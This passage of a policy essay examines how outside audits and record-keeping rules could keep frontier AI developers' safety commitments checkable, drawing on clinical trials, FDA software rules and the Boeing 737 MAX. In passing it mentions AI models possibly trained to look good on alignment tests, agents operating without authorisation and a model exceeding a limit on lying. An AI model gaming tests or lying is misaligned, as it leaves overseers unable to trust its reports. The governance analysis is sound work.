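Two reviews can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make that difference explicit. Several METR staff contributed, and Miles Brundage now works at AVERI, which promotes such audits, so they have a stake in the field.

| Level | How the auditors work | What they can conclude |
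|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Rely heavily on what the company provides, as in the best current practice | Mainly whether claims about a particular system hold up, assuming that the company's information is sound |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information and rely less on the company's statements | Whether the company's claims hold up across its wider operations |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Much the same with greater confidence, though without ruling out serious deception |
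| AAL-4 | Verify enough that they need not trust the company | That the company has not deceived them in any way that matters |

Brundage and colleagues think that every frontier developer should have audits at AAL-1 or above and that the leading companies should soon move up to AAL-2. They consider the two highest levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now.

METR's October review of the misalignment argument looks like AAL-1, because its only source was a company document. The November assessment was closer to AAL-2, because METR could question staff and analyse internal data itself. But that assessment covered only one question, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Neither review could rule out that Anthropic had withheld something important from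 METR.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, so that the finding lapses when an assumption fails. For METR's October review, the obvious assumption to state would be how capable the models were.

A more basic difficulty, raised by Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that developers rarely make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI that anyone could clearly verify or refute. They publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. An assurance level reflects only how thoroughly an auditor checked a claim, so a company could earn a high level for a claim that has little to do with that risk.

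### Independence, cost and consent

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replied in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for that role. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

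METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Disclosing these ties lets readers judge the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. METR's public criticism of Anthropic is better evidence of its independence, since an evaluator eager to please the company would have softened at least some of it. METR has said that Anthropic's arguments were inadequate, that a survey result was miscounted and that the company may have crossed a threshold without saying so.

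The criticism about staffing is harder to answer. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about half a year of one person's work, for one question at one company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot, assessed the risk of AI agents operating without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It provides a useful comparison between developers, but includes only those that agreed to take part. Demand for evaluators is about to rise because the companies in the White House Accord have promised to hire theirs by 31 December.

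Outside evaluation also needs funding. An evaluator that refuses developers' money depends on donors, while one that charges the developers it evaluates has a reason to want to be invited back. Brundage and colleagues suggest mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on other ways to fund audits.

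Gyges is most persuasive about authority. Bank supervisors can enter a bank without its consent, whereas METR can examine Anthropic only while Anthropic agrees. METR planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic stopped the check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, so every evaluator in its position has a reason to choose its complaints carefully.

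Congress could seek the evidence without Anthropic's consent. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which could let lawmakers see the redacted evidence without revealing it to competitors. California's dispute with OpenAI over subpoenas suggests that this could take a long time, and a measurement of how fast AI is improving is much less useful if it arrives a year late.

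## Which rules would keep changing commitments checkable?

Record-keeping rules could save overseers much of the work of reconstructing an old promise, though they would not give outside evaluators the authority they lack. Other rules could stop a developer from dropping a promise just before it applies. Medicine and aviation have tried several rules of both kinds, with mixed results.

### Clinical trials that changed their outcomes

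Researchers who test a treatment are supposed to register, before the trial begins, which outcomes they will measure. Without such a baseline, they could measure many outcomes and report whichever came out well. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on each of 20 unrelated outcomes, the chance that it appears to work on at least one is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%.

Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked whether five leading medical journals held researchers to their registered outcomes. For each of the 67 trials the journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015, they compared the report with the protocol written before the trial started or, if no such protocol was public, with the trial's registry entry. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, guidelines that require researchers to report every outcome they specified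 in advance and to declare and explain any changes.

Researchers had correctly reported 76% of their primary (main) outcomes and 55% of their secondary outcomes. They had also added 365 new outcomes without saying so, an average of 5.4 per trial. Only nine of the 67 trials needed no correction. Goldacre and colleagues wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters (40%). *The Lancet* published 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none.

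The editors' replies resemble arguments about AI safety frameworks. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said that any interested reader could compare the documents, but the comparison took Goldacre and colleagues one to seven hours per trial. Both that journal and *JAMA* said they lacked the space to print every outcome, although the average report included five undeclared ones. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* objected that specifying outcomes in advance "is not an altar at which to worship" and that early plans can be wrong.

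CONSORT, the reporting guideline for clinical trials, lets researchers change the outcomes they planned to measure if they report the change. Goldacre and colleagues counted every declared change as correct reporting, whatever the reason for it. They also added two outcomes to their own study after writing its protocol, and declared both.

The researchers treated all discrepancies alike, without assessing whether each one misled doctors, and their figures for the *British Medical Journal* come from only three trials. Still, the study shows that a dated public baseline and an agreed rule about changes can achieve little if nobody has to enforce them. Keeping several baselines is also risky. For one trial, the researchers found three different sets of outcomes from the same period, in two registries and a protocol. Overseers of Anthropic and OpenAI could face the same difficulty, because each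 company has one framework for the public and another for regulators.

### Medical software that can change within limits

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before companies can sell them. This is awkward for devices that use AI, because the maker may want to retrain the software regularly and a new application each time would be slow. The agency's answer is a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should contain three things:

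- a description of the changes the maker intends to make
- the methods it will use to develop, validate and introduce them
- an assessment of their impact

Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans and wants to retrain it twice a year with scans from more hospitals. In its plan, the company would describe the retraining and rule out any change to the software's purpose. It would also specify a test, such as finding at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed set of scans, and what happens if a new version fails. In the impact assessment, it might warn that the software could improve on scans from one make of scanner and get worse on scans from another, and explain how the test would reveal this.

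The FDA reviews the company's plan for changing its software together with the application for the device. If it authorises both, the company can make the planned changes without applying again. Some other changes still require a new application, according to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*. The software can therefore keep changing within fixed limits that the company had to persuade the FDA to accept. A company has good reason to propose acceptable limits because the FDA can keep its device off the market.

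### What regulators were not told about the 737 MAX

Boeing added a software function called MCAS to its 737 MAX airliner to improve how the plane handled. MCAS could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. The original version worked only at high speeds, in conditions that passenger flights rarely meet, and could move the stabiliser at most 0.6 degrees.

In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane, Boeing changed MCAS so that it also worked at low speeds and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far as before. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, Boeing's managers approved the new design on the morning of 30 March. About three hours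 later, the company's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot did.

Boeing told the committee that it had informed the FAA of the wider operating range "on numerous occasions" and that FAA staff had watched the new version work during test flights. This is compatible with what the Department of Transportation's inspector general found. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020), FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but Boeing had not submitted documents detailing the change, and key certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training said they did not know about it. The Columbian's *Inspector general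 report details how Boeing played down MCAS* adds that Boeing revised its hazard assessments but did not send them to the FAA.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review's international panel similarly found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with each other. This made the implications hard to recognise.

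Two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. In a 2021 agreement described in the Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing admitted conspiring to defraud the United States. Prosecutors said the FAA had based its decision about pilot training on "incomplete and inaccurate information about MCAS".

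Poor records were only one cause of the crashes. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing overestimated how quickly pilots would react. But the case shows that a company can follow a process while the regulator's information goes out of date. A later audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

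Boeing tracked versions internally. Revision B of its MCAS requirements, from July 2015, had the 0.6-degree limit, and revision D, from 30 March 2016, had a 2.5-degree limit. However, the House committee cites the international panel's finding that the certification plans and a preliminary safety assessment did not describe the expanded function. FAA staff could therefore read an assessment of "MCAS" without realising that the name now covered a much more powerful design.

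### Better records

Zhu proposes that AI developers list every material change to a commitment and label it as a strengthening or a weakening, in a form that readers can check against the text. If Larch, the hypothetical developer, replaced "will not release until" with "will consider" in its release rule, it would have to quote both phrases and label the change a weakening. An overseer could find the change in a minute, and a false label would be evidence that Larch had misled the public.

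The list would take work to prepare. Anthropic would have needed 86 entries for version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but given how much it wrote about that revision, it could probably have found the time. Deciding which changes are material, and whether each strengthens or weakens a commitment, would be harder. A regulator could follow Zhu in counting mixed changes as weakenings. The regulator should also require the list to put weakenings first, because a developer could otherwise hide one serious change among 85 small ones.

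A mandatory redline would take almost no effort, because software can produce one, and it would show any change missing from the list. But in the one redlined revision that Zhu traced in full, the redline did not show the direction of two of the five material changes. If a developer rewrites a whole document, the redline will mark nearly every line and be of little use to a reader in a hurry. Overseers therefore need both the list and a redline to check it against.

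Overseers also need the earlier versions of a developer's commitments. ClinicalTrials.gov shows that permanent archives are practical. It keeps earlier versions of its entries, and Goldacre and colleagues could look up what researchers had planned before a trial began. Someone other than the developer should keep the archive, because a company can withdraw files from its own website, as Anthropic did with three versions of its compliance framework.

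The archive could publish a hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, so two files with the same version number but different hashes would reveal an unannounced edit. Zhu recorded hashes for all the framework files in the study. The main difficulty with an archive is protecting sensitive passages, such as details of how a company guards its model weights. The archive could keep the full text confidential, publish a redacted copy, and publish hashes of both.

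Models, like documents, need version identifiers. A developer could calculate one hash from a model's weights and another from the system prompt, filters and tools around it. The model card would give both hashes for the version the developer tested, and the product would display the current ones. If either hash differed, users would know that the card described a different version.

Two hashes are better than one because companies often change a system prompt or a filter without changing the weights. An overseer would want to know about both kinds of change but would usually worry more about new weights. But a company that runs several variants at once would produce many identifiers, mostly for trivial changes. It would also reveal to competitors how often it updates its products.

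Outsiders can't recalculate the hash of a model they don't have, so they would have to trust the developer or send in an auditor. Statistical comparisons of the model's answers would provide a partial check, because the developer would need to explain a large change in the answers under an unchanged identifier. The 737 MAX case suggests that an identifier helps a regulator only if every safety assessment specifies the version it covers and the regulator learns when that version has been replaced. Boeing had revision letters, but FAA staff were working with documents that did not reflect the latest revision.

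### Slower changes

Better records let an overseer see that a developer has weakened a commitment, and a notice period would give the overseer time to respond. Suppose the law required 30 days' notice before any weakening took effect. If Larch announced on 1 February that it was loosening its release rule, the January wording would remain in force until 3 March. If it released the model on 10 February without calling in the outside experts, it would break its own rule. During the notice period, directors could ask questions, employees could object and a regulator could request the evidence behind the change.

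Changes that strengthen a commitment could take effect immediately, since nobody needs protection from a stricter promise. If a developer strengthened some commitments and weakened others in the same revision, only the changes that weaken commitments would have to wait.

The delay would sometimes do harm. If a safeguard turned out to block legitimate medical research, the developer would have to leave it in place for another month. Announcing a weaker security rule in advance could also help thieves plan. A regulator could shorten the notice or keep it confidential in such cases, but it would then need staff who could judge the request quickly. Developers might also announce weakenings long before they needed them, to have them ready.

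Larch could get around a notice period by waiting until 4 March to release its model. A freeze rule would prevent this by applying the old text to any model already in testing when the developer announced the change. Larch could then apply its looser rule to its next model, but not to the one whose results it had already seen.

Similarly, in aviation, the FAA's Changed Product Rule normally requires a manufacturer that modifies an existing aircraft to meet the requirements in force on the day it applies for certification. Boeing applied for the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received its certificate in March 2017. It did not have to meet rules that took effect between those dates, though it chose to comply with some of them.

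The FAA amends its rules to improve safety, so freezing them at an earlier date usually makes compliance easier for the manufacturer. But AI developers have mostly loosened their existing commitments, as Zhu found, so freezing the old text would usually make compliance harder for them. A freeze rule for AI should therefore apply only when a developer weakens a commitment, and models in testing should have to meet any stricter rule the developer adopts.

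The 737 also shows how a freeze can last too long. Exceptions in the Changed Product Rule let a manufacturer keep using older requirements, and some of the requirements for the 737 MAX dated from 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. It recommended evaluating every change as part of the whole aircraft.

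An AI developer could create a similar problem by repeatedly updating an old model. If every update counted as a new model, the developer could escape the freeze by retraining slightly, but if none did, an outdated rule could apply for years. The old rule could instead apply to updates until the developer had fully reassessed the model and an outside reviewer had agreed that the new rule was suitable. The freeze would also need a clear starting date, such as the first dangerous-capability test or the first time staff used the model for real work, whichever came first. Developers could delay a formal test more easily than they could put off using the model themselves.

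Limits approved in advance would restrict developers less often, because developers could make changes within the limits immediately. Larch might get approval to update its model every month as long as no version solved more than five extra laboratory problems out of 100. The plan would have to set that limit relative to the version that Larch fully assessed, so that small increases couldn't add up. If that version solved 50 problems, the limit would be 55 for every later version.

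A developer could also plan changes to its rules in this way. In January, Larch could write that it would raise its limit from 60 problems to 70 if, in a trial with 200 amateurs, the model helped them no more than a search engine did. Raising the limit after that result would keep the January commitment, but raising it without that result would be a weakening, and the notice and freeze rules would apply.

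The FDA's approach would be hard to copy in full. A stroke detector does one job, so its maker can list most of the ways a change could go wrong. A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to do the same, as OpenAI found when it updated GPT-4o. The approach also needs a regulator with the authority to approve the plan. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Code requires developers to get a regulator's approval before releasing a model, so a government that wanted this would have to create a much more powerful agency.

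### Standards that developers don't write

Developers could still write weak commitments under all of these rules. The Midas Project argues that auditing alone can't fix this, because an auditor can only confirm that a company followed a standard, not that the standard is strong. It prefers the arrangement in American accounting, where a company can't redefine profit before a bad quarter because the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a nonprofit with technical expertise, writes the rules for financial reporting. A federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees the board.

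When accounting standards change, they change for every company. When a company switches from one permitted method to another, it normally has to restate its earlier figures using the new method, so that investors can compare the years. Similarly, an AI developer that adopts a new test could run its old models on it.

The comparison with accounting is weaker for measurement. Accountants mostly record things that have happened, such as sales, whereas a safety standard must address catastrophes that have not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers specify the highest risk they will accept, as a probability and a severity. Anyone could then see whether a developer had raised that limit, even if its tests and safeguards kept changing. All twelve developers scored below 25% on this criterion. But if a standard allowed, for instance, a one-in-10,000 chance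 per year of an attack that killed 1,000 people, no current test could establish whether a model met it, and experts would have to argue over estimates.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a different arrangement called regulatory markets. As The Midas Project describes it, the government would decide what outcomes it wants, and private bodies that it licenses and oversees would compete to develop technical methods for achieving them. In Larch's case, the government might require that models not significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. One licensed body might test for this with laboratory trials, and another by having experts try to get around a model's safeguards.

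Licensing private bodies to oversee developers could suit a field in which tests become outdated within months, since these bodies could update their methods without waiting for a legislature. The government also would not have to hire all the experts itself. But developers might choose the most lenient body, and bodies might become lenient to attract them, so the government would have to withdraw licences from those whose methods failed. For rare disasters, it might not find out which methods had failed until too late. It would therefore have to test the bodies itself, for example by giving them models with known dangerous abilities to see if they noticed.

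The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of delegating oversight. By November 2016, the FAA had handed 79 of the plane's 91 certification plans to Boeing, whose employees did the work on the agency's behalf. The inspector general's office found that the arrangement did not ensure these employees were independent enough. Hadfield and Clark's private bodies would at least be separate from the developers, but the government would still need enough expertise to notice if those bodies did their job badly.

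An outside standard would relieve one pressure on developers. Karnofsky said that Anthropic's old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. If another body set the threshold and decided when a model had crossed it, Anthropic's staff would not have to make that decision while rivals continued building. The standard would also bind those rivals, so Anthropic would lose less by complying. But an independent body could set a lower standard than Anthropic had chosen for itself, especially if the industry supplied most of its experts.

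### Would strict rules lock in mistakes?

Critics of fixed rules can point out that AI developers have often been wrong about what to measure. If a notice period and a freeze had applied since 2023, companies would have spent more time running tests they already knew were poor. The Midas Project accepts the policy analyst Dean Ball's point that policymakers probably shouldn't write technical standards, but argues that this is no reason to let companies write their own.

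Lists, redlines and archives largely avoid the objection, because they let a developer change any rule as long as it records and declares the change, as in clinical trials. Notice periods and freezes restrict developers more, but only to a limited extent. A developer could adopt a better test the day it discovers it, as long as it also reports the old test's result and, for models already in testing, obeys the stricter of the two. It would lose time only when the old rule forbade a release that the new one allowed. Sometimes the old rule would be mistaken and the delay unnecessary, but an overseer also most needs to see the evidence when the two rules conflict in this way.

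The concern that strict rules would discourage ambitious promises is harder to answer. If a company can't easily withdraw a promise, its lawyers will recommend a vaguer one. Anthropic's thin compliance framework suggests that companies already respond this way to legal liability. Vague baselines are a problem in medicine too. Editors at *Annals of Internal Medicine* complained to Goldacre and colleagues that registry entries were often too vague to use. The researchers replied that a trial report should then disclose that the outcomes had not been adequately specified.

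An independent standard could set a minimum that companies can't avoid through vague wording. For anything above the minimum, a developer could label some statements as commitments and others as goals, as Anthropic does with its safety roadmap. The notice and freeze rules would apply only to the commitments. Companies would probably make fewer commitments as a result, and the public would lose a useful way to put some pressure on them. But overseers can't rely much on a promise that a company would make only if it could withdraw it the same day.

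### Four cases

Four earlier cases provide a rough test of these proposals. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause and did not fully announce many less prominent changes in the same revision. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex after reading an unwritten condition into its misalignment clause. Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think and referred people to tests of an older model. xAI released a coding model that exceeded its limit on lying and said the limit did not cover coding.

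Listing changes and publishing redlines would have helped only in Anthropic's case. Even there, they would have helped only with the less prominent changes, because the company had announced that it was ending its promise to pause. A 30-day notice period would have given critics time to object to ending the promise, but Anthropic could still have ended it in March. A freeze would have kept the promise in force for any model already in testing. Anthropic says that no model had triggered the promise, so the practical effect might have been small.

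The same rules would have missed what OpenAI and xAI did, because neither company changed its text. A regulator could extend the rules by requiring a developer to announce any new exemption or interpretation 30 days before relying on it. xAI published its limit only a week before releasing the coding model, so it could not have given that much notice. But a developer can always insist that its interpretation isn't new. To settle such a dispute before the release, someone outside the company would have to rule on what the commitment means. An independent standards body could do this if the law gave it the power.

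Identifiers would have been most useful in Google's case. If the update was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, as the evidence suggests, a different hash on 12 February would have shown outsiders that Deep Think had new weights, a week before they could infer it. The hash would not have shown whether Google had finished its new safety tests.

Limits approved in advance do best in the table, mainly because they require a regulator that can block a release or reject a change. Even without a change control plan, a regulator with that power could have intervened in all four cases, though it might also have approved everything the companies did.

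The ratings in the table are the author's judgements. "Prevented" means the rule would have stopped the conduct at the time if someone had enforced it. "Exposed" means it would have given outsiders important information they lacked. "Missed" means it would have made little difference. The table leaves out the possible extension to new interpretations.

| Proposal | RSP version 3.0 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3 Deep Think | xAI's MASK limit |
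|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of material changes with their direction | Exposed the less prominent changes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Redlines and permanent archives | Exposed the less prominent changes | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Model version identifiers | Missed | Missed | Exposed the new model | Missed |
| 30-day notice of weakenings | Prevented the change for 30 days | Missed | Missed | Missed |
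| Old text governs models in testing | Prevented the change for those models only | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Change limits approved in advance | Prevented, unless the regulator agreed | Prevented, unless the regulator agreed | Prevented, unless the regulator agreed | Prevented, unless the regulator agreed |
| Standards from an independent body | Prevented, if the standard required a pause | Prevented, if the body could rule before release | Exposed, if the standard required Google to publish its new tests | Prevented, if the body could rule before release |
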